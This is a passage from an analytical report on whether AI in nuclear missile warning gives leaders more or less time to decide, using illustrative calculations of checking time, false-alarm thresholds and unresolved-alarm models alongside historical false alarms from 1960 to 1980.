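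Amoroso and colleagues conclude that checking an AI system's outputs may take as much time as the system saves, or more. Developers measure a model's accuracy over many cases, and even an excellent result does not establish that the model is right about a particular case. A detector that is nearly always right may still report an attack that is not happening. One such report could lead to an unjustified nuclear strike, so staff have to check every reported attack, however good the system's record. Checking takes longer because the model is opaque. To judge whether an output is true, people may need to know what it is based on, but a deep neural network computes its answer through a very large number of internal values that nobody can read as reasons. Experiments with deliberately misleading inputs have also shown that models make mistakes no person would make.

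They also have a legal reason for wanting the check. A state that uses force in self-defence must judge whether force is necessary and proportionate. Lawyers disagree about whether a state that honestly mistakes a false alarm for an attack has any excuse, and most of that debate has concerned cyberattacks. In the nuclear case, Amoroso and colleagues want leaders to have "quality" time to establish what is happening before they consider a response.

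A rare error by a learned model could be catastrophic, but so could one by a conventional radar program or a tired crew, and staff checked warnings long before machine learning. The effect on the time budget depends on whether a learned model requires more checking than the method it replaces. Amoroso and colleagues assume that it does but offer no measurements, and none appear to be public for missile warning.

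The argument about opacity depends on how an officer checks a track. If she doubts it, she can examine the infrared data herself without understanding the network that produced the track. This may be quick for a single bright launch, but it repeats the work that the software was supposed to spare her.

bidt's *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, from a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, goes further. It argues that staff will hardly be able to check the machine's output in the time available and "can only believe what the machine delivers". If that is right, the saved seconds are real, but only because nobody is checking.

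### Seconds saved and seconds spent

Let s be the processing time that software saves and v the additional time people spend checking its output. The change in the time left for deliberation is then

change = s − v

If a model saves 55 seconds but staff need 90 seconds to check its output, people have 35 seconds less to deliberate. These figures are illustrative, not measurements of any system. In Blair's timetable, they would raise human time H from eight minutes to eight minutes 55 seconds, because H includes checking. After the check, seven minutes 25 seconds would remain for the briefing and deliberation. An official could therefore truthfully report that the software had increased human time, even though the president had less time to think.

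Several changes could turn the net loss of time into a gain. The new check might replace an old one, in which case only the difference in their lengths would count. Staff might do part of the checking while others connected the president, which takes about five minutes in Blair's timetable. A clearer display could also shorten the check, and a check of less than 55 seconds would leave a gain.

| Illustrative case, in seconds | Saved (s) | Extra checking (v) | Change in deliberation |
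|---|---|---|---|
| New 90-second check on top of existing ones | 55 | 90 | −35 |
| New check replaces an old one of 40 seconds | 55 | 50 | +5 |
| 60 seconds of the check overlap with the call to the president | 55 | 30 | +25 |
| Nobody checks | 55 | 0 | +55 |

The largest gain in the table comes from having no check, so a larger gain is not necessarily a better result.

Even instant software could save at most the three minutes of Blair's initial assessment, but a difficult check has no fixed maximum length. If confirming an ambiguous alarm took an extra four minutes, no improvement in processing speed would make up for it.

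With the same figures, a crew can still save time across its whole workload. Suppose software saves 55 seconds on every track and people spend 90 seconds checking a share q of them. The average saving per track is 55 − 90q seconds, so the crew saves time if it checks fewer than about 61% of tracks. Since most tracks are clutter, it could probably check far fewer. The crew would then gain time over a shift, but the president would still lose 35 seconds on the one alarm that mattered, because staff would certainly check it.

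Much of the disagreement arises because Hill and Schiess were describing people who face too many tracks, while Amoroso and colleagues are concerned with a single alarm that could start a nuclear war. The two problems overlap if a nuclear launch occurs during a conventional barrage. As Hayes points out, regional and strategic warning in the United States share satellites and ground stations, so crews might have to pick out the nuclear launch on a crowded screen. Triage could then save the president more time than the check takes.

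### How saved time is lost again

Even when s exceeds v, people keep the difference only if nobody uses it for something else. For example, if software finishes the initial assessment in two minutes instead of three, a command may move the crews' reporting deadline from minute four to minute three. The president gains a minute, at least on paper, but can only hear a summary of the data. The crews, who can examine the data, lose the extra time they would need when the software's answer looked wrong.

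Dropping checks under time pressure has some precedent. In peacetime, operators must take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, to send a regional missile warning. According to Hayes, SI 534-16 allows a site commander to drop the second action in a crisis or war. The rule does not concern machine learning, and regional missiles may arrive within minutes, so the commander may have good reason to use it. But dropping the second action removes a safeguard against accidental warnings when a mistaken one could do more harm.

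Performance standards can have a similar effect. SI 534-16 lists ten measures for evaluating regional warning. They can't be read in the released copy, but Hayes says they cover intervals such as the time from sensor data to report and the delay before a message reaches everyone. An office that evaluates crews on such intervals would be tempted to make the machine's best time the new standard. Buyers also ask for speed. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports that the Defense Innovation Unit wants contractors to demonstrate "significant speed and accuracy improvements" over existing systems. A product could meet that demand without giving anyone more time to think.

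Commands can also give each operator more alerts. If a crew of six can process a track in half the time, its commander can let the crew examine each track more carefully, double the number of tracks or cut the crew to three. Only the first choice gives people more time per track. Commanders face pressure to add tracks, because more sensitive sensors produce more of them and the United States is launching many more satellites. A Space Force commander quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Is Testing AI to Automate Ops—and Eyeing More* said that the service would need all the machine learning it could get "to operate at the speed we need to". There is less sign of pressure to shrink crews. The DVIDS profile notes that Lieutenant General Gregory Gagnon, who leads the Space Force's Combat Forces Command, has publicly called for more personnel.

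Competition with adversaries gives militaries another reason to use the time AI saves to act faster. In a two-week experiment in Las Vegas, Air Force and Space Force personnel used AI tools for combat decisions. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who valued the tools because they could "accelerate the kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Warrior Maven, a defence news site, attributes the experiment's urgency to the need to decide faster than an adversary. Speed is also a goal for Golden Dome, the US missile-defence programme. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior military leaders see a key role for AI as the programme's command system takes shape. Amoroso and colleagues fear that each side will match the other's pace until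 neither has time to deliberate.

This fear is more justified for conventional combat than for the half-hour of a nuclear attack. When two air-defence units or two artillery forces fight each other, the slower one may lose. But a Russian missile does not arrive sooner because Russian officers use faster software, so F stays the same and the decision window does not shrink.

A rival's software could still indirectly shorten the time people have to decide. Horowitz and colleagues note that machine learning might help a country find mobile missiles and submarines, although tracking them closely enough to destroy them all at once would remain difficult. A government that feared losing those forces would have more reason to act before incoming missiles landed. Horowitz and colleagues expect governments with vulnerable arsenals to accept the most risk from automation, because they have the most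 to lose by responding slowly.

Faster warning may also start a sequence of moves before anyone launches an attack. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary by Dennis Phua for a Singapore school of international studies, distinguishes warning from interpretation. When China held exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, other governments could see the ships and aircraft but could not tell whether they were watching political signalling, coercion or preparation for war. Software can speed up detection much more than judgements about intentions. A government may also feel that it needs less certainty to take a precaution than to conclude that an attack is coming, so it deploys forces or raises readiness while it is still interpreting the situation. The other side then reacts, which gives the government more to interpret. Rather than slowing down warning, Phua proposes asking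 before each response whether others will see it, whether it is reversible, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it narrows later options.

### Time pressure from superiors

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish inherent from induced scarcity of time. Scarcity is inherent when the situation sets the deadline, as a missile's flight time does. It is induced when superiors press people to keep up with a machine even though the situation allows more time.

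Their example of induced scarcity is Israel's alleged use of AI to select bombing targets in Gaza. They rely on 2023 and 2024 investigations by +972 Magazine and Local Call, which drew on anonymous Israeli military sources. These sources described software, including programs called Gospel and Lavender, that generated lists of potential targets for people to approve or reject. The number of targets generated reportedly rose from 50 a year to 100 a day. One source compared the work to a factory and said superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. Another reported spending about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked before authorising a bombing, just long enough to check that the target was male.

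Checking 100 targets at 20 seconds each would take 33 minutes. A single reviewer working an eight-hour day could have given each target nearly five minutes. The figures of 100 targets and 20 seconds come from separate reports, and Lavender may have marked a very different number of people in a day, so this calculation is not a reconstruction of what happened. It illustrates how a short check can result from a choice about output and staffing rather than an external deadline.

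The reported check, which was whether the target was male, would also have caught very few of the system's errors. According to the investigations, the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, sometimes marking people with only a loose connection to a militant group or none. Amoroso and colleagues argue that the practice they describe violated the duty to take precautions in attack. Messmer also mentions reports that Lavender's operators lacked time to verify its recommendations. All of this depends on testimony that outsiders cannot easily test, and Amoroso and colleagues describe the system's use as "alleged".

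Even without setting a quota, superiors can pressure operators to check recommendations quickly. An operator who wrongly overrides the software can expect personal blame, whereas one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the software. Accepting is also quicker. Over time, both incentives encourage shorter checks, and automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite evidence against it, makes those checks less likely to catch errors.

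Nuclear warning crews, by contrast, assess possible attacks on their own country and have no reason to want a high count of confirmed attacks. But some of their time pressure is also induced. A missile's flight time is fixed, but commanders decide when crews must report, how many tracks each crew handles and whether an officer is penalized for asking for another minute. They could relax any of these constraints without new sensors. If they don't, faster software may just give them a reason to ask for the report sooner.

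## How speed is traded against false alarms

A crew that has to report sooner has less evidence to go on. It will either raise more false alarms or, if it requires the same certainty as before, miss some real attacks or confirm them too late. The loss of accuracy depends on how clearly the sensors separate missiles from clutter, how rare attacks are and how fast evidence arrives.

### Setting the threshold

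Warning software typically reduces the data on an event to a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. In an invented example, harmless events score 0 on average and missiles score 4. Each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The two curves overlap, so a few harmless events score higher than a few missiles. In the last column of the table, a better sensor gives missiles an average score of 6.

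| Threshold | False alarms per 10,000 harmless events | Missiles missed | Missiles missed with a better sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 228 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 13.5 | 16% | 0.13% |
| 3.72 | 1 | 39% | 1.1% |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 3.72 removes more than 99% of the false alarms, but the original system then misses 39% of the missiles. As long as the curves overlap, no threshold removes both kinds of error.

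According to Hayes, SI 534-16 treats this trade-off as one that can be adjusted separately for detection, discrimination and notification. A command can therefore make its sensors very sensitive and be stricter in later steps. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, describes American practice in much this way. The sensors had to be highly sensitive, so they produced many indications that had nothing to do with missiles, and officers dealt with these in conferences.

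Marsh also states that one cannot make either error less likely without making the other more likely, which is true only if the evidence stays the same. With the better sensor in the table, the strictest threshold misses 1.1% of missiles instead of 39%, at the same rate of false alarms. Waiting for more readings can have the same effect, which is why time matters so much to accuracy.

### Rare attacks and frequent clutter

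Even a very accurate system can produce alarms that are nearly all false. Suppose sensors pick up 10,000 harmless events a year, the system misreads one in 10,000 of them as an attack, and a real attack comes once in 1,000 years. The system then raises one false alarm a year, or 1,000 for every real attack. Even if it never misses an attack, the chance that any given alarm is real is 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%.

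The assumed number of events is low. Official figures put potential missile events at 6,500 a month, or 78,000 a year, which would produce nearly eight false alarms a year at the same error rate. To make an alarm as likely to be true as false, engineers would have to cut the error rate in the original example from one in 10,000 to one in ten million.

The attack rate is a guess, and in a crisis a government would guess higher. If it put the chance of an attack during a tense month at 1%, and false alarms continued at their usual rate of one-twelfth per month, an alarm in that month would have about an 11% chance of being real. It would be reasonable to take such an alarm more seriously than one in a quiet month, but it would still probably be false.

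American procedures reportedly included an adjustment of this kind. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, cite Blair's account that NORAD gave strategic intelligence about the likelihood of war the same weight as infrared satellites or ground radar. Positive indications from any two of the three were enough for a high-confidence assessment. In a crisis, the intelligence would already be positive, so an alarm from either the satellites or the radar could provide the second indication.

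Intelligence can justify a higher estimate of the chance that an attack is coming, but it cannot show whether a particular hot spot is a missile. If that estimate is still only a few per cent, treating intelligence as equal to a sensor reading gives it too much weight. False alarms may also become more frequent in a crisis. According to the same account, NORAD worried that saboteurs might be behind an unexplained sensor failure, and in a nuclear crisis it would have counted such a failure as a positive sign of attack. Officers could then have taken an ordinary breakdown as evidence of war at a time when they needed less evidence to be convinced.

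### How long the evidence takes

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to stop collecting evidence as early as possible without exceeding a chosen error rate. His method, the sequential test, updates a running total after each reading instead of fixing the number of readings in advance. It divides the probability of the reading if there were an attack by its probability if there were none, then adds the natural logarithm of this ratio to the total.

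The total rises with evidence for an attack and falls with evidence against it. Let alpha be the tolerated probability of raising an alarm over a harmless event, and beta the tolerated probability of dismissing a real attack. The test raises an alarm when the total reaches about ln((1 − beta)/alpha), and dismisses the event when the total falls to about ln(beta/(1 − alpha)). Between these bounds, it takes another reading. If beta is small, the upper bound is close to ln(1/alpha).

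The average wait before a true alarm is then roughly

waiting time = ln(1/alpha) / average evidence per minute

The bound is 6.9 for an alpha of one in a thousand and 13.8 for an alpha of one in a million. The system with the smaller alpha allows a thousandth as many false alarms but needs only about twice as long. If a reading arrives every ten seconds and each one doubles the odds of an attack, the system with the larger alpha needs ten readings, or 100 seconds, and the one with the smaller alpha needs 20, or 200 seconds.

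The lower bound determines how fast crews can dismiss harmless events. If they tolerate dismissing one real missile in a thousand, the total has to fall to about −6.9 before they move on. Tightening this to one in a million roughly doubles the time they spend on a harmless event. Allowing fewer false alarms slows the response to a real attack.

Alpha is an error rate per harmless event, so calculating the chance that an alarm is true also requires the base rate. With 10,000 harmless events a year and one attack in 1,000 years, the initial odds are ten million to one against an attack. Reaching 99% confidence takes 30 doublings of the odds, or five minutes if each reading doubles them and readings arrive every ten seconds. After three minutes, the length of the initial assessment in Blair's timetable, the odds would have doubled 18 times and the probability of an attack would be under 3%.

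A large attack would supply evidence much faster than this, because every missile adds readings. Marsh similarly says that a threat is easier to recognise when more missiles appear, and that a single missile is the difficult case. But a computer fault can display a hundred missiles as easily as one, and a crew that counts them as a hundred separate pieces of evidence will be confident that a false alarm is real.

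The calculation depends on the readings being independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't make an error in the next more likely. Successive readings of the same hot spot by the same satellite are often not independent. If sunlight on a cloud resembles an exhaust plume in one reading, it will probably still resemble one ten seconds later. The running total then keeps rising, although the crew has learned almost nothing new.

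Suppose that one harmless event in 10,000 comes from a persistent fault that looks like a missile for as long as anyone watches. The actual false-alarm rate then cannot fall below one in 10,000. Setting alpha to one in a million doubles the wait but does not remove these faults. Faster processing has the same limit, because reading the same sensor twice as often does not provide twice as much independent evidence. To achieve a lower rate, crews need evidence that the same fault cannot affect.

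### Alarms that outlast the window

Some alarms stay ambiguous until the decision window closes, so leaders have to act or hold back without knowing whether the attack is real. Researchers built a model in the 1980s to estimate how often this would happen. Marsh describes a 1984 version by the mathematician Linn Sennott and the computer scientist Brian Crissey, in which war follows if an alarm takes too long to resolve. The two then worked with the political scientist Michael Wallace on a risk assessment of a superpower crisis. Barrett and colleagues adopted the model's central assumption in 2013.

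Let L be the number of alarms a year, T the average time needed to resolve one, and W the decision window. If resolution times follow an exponential distribution, the share of alarms still open when the window closes is exp(−W/T). The yearly number of such alarms is

unresolved alarms a year = L × exp(−W/T)

| Alarms a year (L) | Window in minutes (W) | Mean time to resolve in minutes (T) | Unresolved a year | Roughly one every |
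|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 0.07 | 15 years |
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 0.50 | 2 years |
| 10 | 10 | 1.5 | 0.013 | 79 years |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 0.03 | 30 years |

Cutting the window from ten minutes to six makes unresolved alarms more than seven times as common. Resolving alarms half a minute faster makes unresolved alarms about five times rarer, whereas halving the total number of alarms only halves the number left unresolved. To offset the lost four minutes by reducing alarms alone, a command would have to cut them from ten a year to 1.35.

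Staff can lose those four minutes even when the missile flight is no shorter. If a president needs four minutes to deliberate, staff have to resolve the alarm by the sixth minute, or it reaches the president unresolved. An earlier reporting deadline for the crews has the same effect. In this model, demanding faster reports is therefore harmless only if crews can resolve alarms correspondingly faster. With a six-minute window, they would need to cut T from 2 minutes to 1.2 to keep the share of unresolved alarms the same.

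Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, concluded that in a crisis the superpowers would have almost no time to distinguish a false alarm from a real attack unless they adopted launch on warning. If they did adopt it, a lengthy crisis would have about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. Few failures are needed to reach that figure. In 1983, NORAD held 255 conferences to evaluate possible threats, and at that rate a 30-day crisis would include about 21. If one in 30 conferences lasted longer than the time available for a decision, the chance of at least one such failure would be about 50%.

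*Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks”* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) gives estimates for each term. The mean time to resolve an alarm is between one and six minutes, most likely 3.5. In an ICBM attack on the United States, leaders have about 20 minutes to decide if they act on one type of sensor, and about 15 if they apply the stricter standard of waiting for a second type. In an attack from a nearby submarine, they have about three minutes with one type and practically none with two. Russian leaders have practically no time to respond to a nearby submarine attack under either standard.

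With T at 3.5 minutes, 0.3% of alarms would outlast the 20-minute ICBM window and about 40% would outlast the three-minute submarine window. If the window is zero, every alarm outlasts it no matter how fast the processing is, because exp(0) is 1 whatever the value of T.

An unresolved alarm does not necessarily lead to a launch, and Barrett and colleagues treat such an alarm as a serious sign of attack only during a crisis. Their full model also includes the probabilities that a crisis occurs, that officers pass the alarm to leaders and that leaders decide to fire. The median result was a 0.9% chance per year that the United States or Russia would launch in response to mistaken signs of attack, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. This range is so wide that the median is of little use as a forecast.

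The comparisons within the model are more useful. Barrett and colleagues estimated the effect of both countries credibly keeping their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which would lengthen the window without changing how often alarms occurred or how long they took to resolve. The median estimated risk fell from 0.9% to 0.3%, or from 0.3% to 0.03% in a version where leaders would believe an alarm only during a crisis. The size of these reductions depends on the same uncertain inputs.

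### What the 1980s record supports

NORAD's conference counts are the main public data for testing the model. Marsh obtained them from the Air Force.

| Year | Routine conferences | Conferences to evaluate a possible threat | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
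| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Over seven years, NORAD held 999 conferences to evaluate possible threats, and six threat assessment conferences. It had never held a missile attack conference, the stage that brings in the president.

Marsh objects that Sennott and Crissey counted every conference to evaluate a possible threat as a false alarm. NORAD did not, because its officers normally resolved these events by routine procedures before anyone senior had a decision to make. Marsh uses the term only when a display shows missiles heading for defended territory and they turn out not to be real, and she counts only the six threat assessment conferences. The false-alarm rate, L, is about 143 a year on the broad definition and 0.86 on hers. With a ten-minute window and a mean resolution time of two minutes, the broad count gives about one unresolved alarm a year and Marsh's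 gives one every 173 years.

In the model, the broad count of 999 events overstates the danger, because most of them were probably easy to dismiss and could never have lasted ten minutes. The narrow count of six understates it unless T rises as well, because those six were drawn from the hard cases and probably took longer than two minutes on average to resolve.

The model also assumes that alarms are independent and arrive at a constant average rate. A constant rate of 143 a year would produce annual counts mostly between about 119 and 167, but the actual counts rose from 43 to 255. Marsh attributes the increase to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria from the Joint Chiefs of Staff for calling a conference. L therefore depends partly on where officials set the threshold, so it does not measure danger by itself. Some alarms were also not independent. In June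 1980 one faulty computer component caused two false alarms three days apart. If false alarms came independently at about one a year, the chance of a second within three days of the first would be less than 1%.

The weakest part is the assumption that resolution times follow an exponential distribution, which Barrett and colleagues acknowledge rests mainly on mathematical reasoning and not on data. Under this assumption, an alarm that has puzzled a crew for nine minutes is as likely to be resolved in the next minute as one that has just appeared. In practice, a crew would probably resolve the easy alarms quickly, so the ones still open after nine minutes would be mostly hard.

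Suppose instead that crews resolve 90% of alarms in one minute on average and the other 10% in 11 minutes. The mean is still two minutes, but with ten alarms a year and a ten-minute window, an average of 0.40 a year outlast the window, six times as many as before. Cutting the window to six minutes raises the rate to 0.60, a much smaller increase than in the original model, because most of the alarms that outlast six minutes also outlast ten.

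Suppose that new software halves the time for the easy alarms and does nothing for the hard ones. The mean falls from 2 minutes to 1.55, and a command could report that it resolves alarms 22% faster, but the number of alarms that outlast the window remains 0.40. Software that cut the hard cases from 11 minutes to 5.5 would lower that number to 0.16. Average resolution time is therefore a poor measure of whether machine learning is reducing the danger, and the number of alarms still open after ten minutes would be a better one.

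The NORAD record also casts some doubt on the estimate of 3.5 minutes. With that mean and a 15-minute window, about 14 of the 999 conferences should have lasted longer than the window. Some of them would presumably have reached the president, but none did. A mean of two minutes fits better, since it predicts only 0.55 such conferences. Across the full range that Barrett and colleagues consider plausible, one to six minutes, the expected number runs from almost zero to 82. Because the model is so sensitive to the mean resolution time, it cannot produce a trustworthy yearly risk until someone publishes how long real alarms took to resolve.

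That seems unlikely to happen soon. Barrett and colleagues note that NORAD has released no false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s, and there are no comparable Soviet counts. Podvig (2025), a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, calls the Soviet record fragmentary and incomplete, drawn mostly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. He is fairly confident, though, that the most serious incidents are known. The model gives a sound explanation of why a short window is dangerous, but its yearly rates deserve little confidence, whether they are alarming or reassuring.

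### When false alarms are acceptable

How many false alarms a system should tolerate depends on what people do when they hear one. Let B be the loss that a timely response would prevent if the threat were real, and C the loss from responding when there is no threat. Responding is worthwhile on average if the probability that the alarm is true exceeds

C / (B + C)

If a needless response does one-hundredth as much harm as a timely one prevents, people should respond to alarms with a 1% chance of being true, but if it does 99 times as much harm as a timely one prevents, they should wait until they are 99% sure. One warning system may therefore need different thresholds for different responses. Marsh notes that bombers launched to protect them fly to holding positions and can be ordered back, whereas missiles cannot. So a commander can reasonably launch the bombers on evidence far too weak to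 justify firing a missile.

Earthquake alerts are among the warnings that leave the least time for human judgement. The first seismic waves travel through rock at roughly six kilometres a second, and the more destructive ones at about 3.5. If an earthquake begins 100 kilometres from a city and ten kilometres from the nearest sensor, the sensor detects it after about two seconds and the strong shaking reaches the city after 29. Allowing five seconds for computing and transmission leaves about 22 seconds to take cover. A person who spent 20 seconds checking the reading would use up nearly all of that time. Japan and the United States therefore let software send the alerts with no human check.

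These systems sometimes send false alarms. In January 2018 Japan's software treated two small, distant earthquakes as one large one and warned people around Tokyo of strong shaking that never came. In February 2025 Google's phone-based system sent an alert in Brazil for an earthquake that had not happened. In December 2025 the US Geological Survey's automatic system reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada that never occurred, and phones in Nevada and California received the warning. Google's system made the opposite error in February 2023, when it badly underestimated the first of the great earthquakes in Turkey and sent very few of its most urgent warnings.

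Most people who receive a false earthquake alert lose a minute and may trust the next alert less. Repeated errors would be harmful if people stopped taking cover, but an agency can usually undo most of the harm by cancelling a false alert within minutes. A human check would probably prevent some of these errors, but it would also delay many true alerts until they were useless.

Warning of short-range missiles in a war zone follows similar reasoning, and SI 534-16 calls this approach "assured" warning. According to the rationale Hayes quotes, commanders in the region want the fastest possible report rather than an unambiguous one because the missiles arrive so soon, and they accept more false reports as a result. The response is mainly passive defence, such as sending people to shelters, though the same data also support interceptors and attacks on launchers. As with earthquakes, a needless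 trip to a shelter does far less harm than being caught in the open.

The order of the steps reflects this choice. The crew that detects a launch immediately opens a voice conference and reports whether there are one or several missiles, the nearest country to the launch and the areas at risk. The Missile Warning Center hears this at the same moment as the forces in the region, and only afterwards establishes whether the event was real. It then sends a summary that includes the worst case and any information it knows to be false. If a report turns out to be false, the crew must immediately send a cancellation message and announce the cancellation on the conference. If an operator fails to report a missile that meets the criteria, the instruction classes this as "mission failure", a much harsher term than "false report".

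The drafters reverse the priority for strategic warning, which may lead to a nuclear launch. Hayes quotes their requirement that this warning be timely, accurate, continuous and unambiguous, with "little room for error". They do not say which quality to sacrifice when a system cannot have all four, but they relax only timeliness for the survivable backup.

| | Earthquake alert | "Assured" regional missile warning | Strategic missile warning |
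|---|---|---|---|
| Main response | Take cover | Take shelter, prepare defences | Possible nuclear launch |
| Check before the warning goes out | By software only | Brief, by the detecting crew | By several command centres |
| Correction of a false alarm | Cancellation | Cancellation | None once missiles are launched |
| Error accepted more readily | False alarm | False alarm | Delay |

However, the two kinds of missile warning share satellites and ground stations, and separate only when the control station sends regional and strategic data over different communications networks. Crews must categorise each missile correctly, and SI 534-16 lists reporting a regional missile as a strategic event, or the reverse, among the errors they must correct. The document calls the category critical because it "prompts certain actions at the operational and strategic levels". A wrong label could therefore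 send a report made under the looser standard to people who expect the stricter one. Software that classifies missiles faster would help prevent this only if it made fewer such errors than the crews, and the harm from each error would depend on how long the recipients had to notice it.

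## How past false alarms were caught

Past false alarms are a better guide than models to how long people need to recognise that a warning is wrong. Five have become standard cases, though their records differ greatly in quality. Officials wrote detailed reports on the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 within months. Public knowledge of the alarms of 1960, 1983 and 1995 comes largely from memories, press stories and later retellings.

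### The Moon over Greenland, 1960

In October 1960 the United States had just switched on the first radar of its Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), at Thule in Greenland. Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* describes a planned chain of three radars that would alert commanders at least 15 minutes before impact. On 5 October the Moon rising over Norway set off a false alarm at Thule. The radar signalled a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty, according to *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015).

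A radar measures distance by timing the echo of each pulse. An echo from a missile 4,500 kilometres away returns in 0.03 seconds, while one from the Moon takes about 2.6 seconds. By then the radar has sent many more pulses, and a computer that matches the echo to a recent pulse will calculate that the Moon is as close as a missile. Engineers had little experience of this problem. The Pentagon's research directorate pointed out that any radar echo from the Moon would have been remarkable only a few years earlier (DDR&E, 1961).

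Accounts of the night disagree. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports dozens of missiles on the radar and NORAD at its maximum alert level. Time magazine described a television re-creation that showed more than a hundred unknown objects. Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 5 Oktober 1960*, a Danish peace chronology, says that crews fueled missiles and that nobody found the cause for 20 minutes. It also calls the radar "White Alice", the name of a communications network in Alaska, so it deserves little trust. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which cites an official history from 1975, says only that people quickly realized the report was false.

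The difference matters because a 20-minute inquiry would have outlasted the 15 minutes of warning. The alarm went at least as high as NORAD's deputy commander, the Canadian air marshal Roy Slemon. Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a popular retelling, says he called off the alert because he reasoned that the Soviet Union would not strike while its own leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

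### The test attack, 1979

On 9 November 1979, the screens at NORAD's headquarters showed a full-scale Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive. The most useful record is Harold Brown's report to President Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded twelve days later in *NORAD False Alarm*. Brown explained that a simulated attack had accidentally entered the live warning display and that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell it was false.

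The Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, received some data directly from the sensors. Within 60 seconds their officers saw anomalies that a real mass attack would not have produced. NORAD's staff also began to notice inconsistencies after about a minute. The infrared satellites were working normally but showed no launches. The radars were also working and had detected none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles shown on the display.

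The Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that includes the president. The threat assessment conference judged the alarm false less than six minutes after the first warning. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, but that figure is for NORAD's formal assessment that no attack was under way, which may have come after the conference had reached its judgement.

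NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says that missile crews also went on their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. But Brown wrote that nobody had activated a nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. He had reason to reassure the president, but the commanders of those forces could have contradicted him, so his account is probably more accurate.

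The false alarm began during a test of NORAD's computers, when output from software simulating an attack passed "inexplicably" to the live display. Investigators never reproduced the failure. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the usual story that a technician loaded a training tape into the wrong computer, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but its superiors refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Air Force installed a separate test centre for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

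### The faulty chip, 1980

Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the next alarms in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. Bomber crews started their engines as a precaution. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. After another interval, the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles.

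Within minutes, every command post had concluded that the data were wrong because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any sequence a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different attacks.

The cause was apparently a 46-cent chip in the equipment that turned NORAD's results into messages. To check its lines, NORAD constantly sent messages with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. When NORAD recreated the conditions on 6 June to find the fault, the false warning returned and bomber crews started their engines again. Later tests could not make the suspected chip fail, which surprised Carter. GAO auditors count the 6 June alarm among the threat assessment conferences, but the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, states that staff kept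 it below that level.

The best-known story about these alarms is hard to date. Robert Gates, who later became secretary of defense, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was told in a call at three in the morning that about 250 Soviet missiles had been launched, and in a second call that the number was 2,200. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. A minute before he intended to phone Carter, he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive placed the calls in November 1979, but Kimball (2019), who heads the Arms Control Association, places them on 3 June 1980.

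The June date fits better. That alarm began shortly before three, and a fault that turned zeros into 2s could easily have displayed 2,200. NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979) records newspaper reports that officers had not thought the 1979 alarm urgent enough to notify top officials. If the June date is right, those reports may have been correct.

Opinions on the danger in June also vary. The Soviet news agency TASS claimed the world had been "on the brink of a nuclear war" for several minutes, according to The Press (1980), a New Zealand newspaper. Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had not been close to starting one. If Gates's story belongs to June, the alarm came within a minute of reaching the president even though duty officers were already confident it was false, since corrections, like warnings, take time to travel up the chain of command.

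The senators noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had decided that the data were wrong, and asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that arrived while they were still looking for the fault. Some precautions also continued after they were no longer needed. For example, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat.

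### Petrov and the Soviet satellites, 1983

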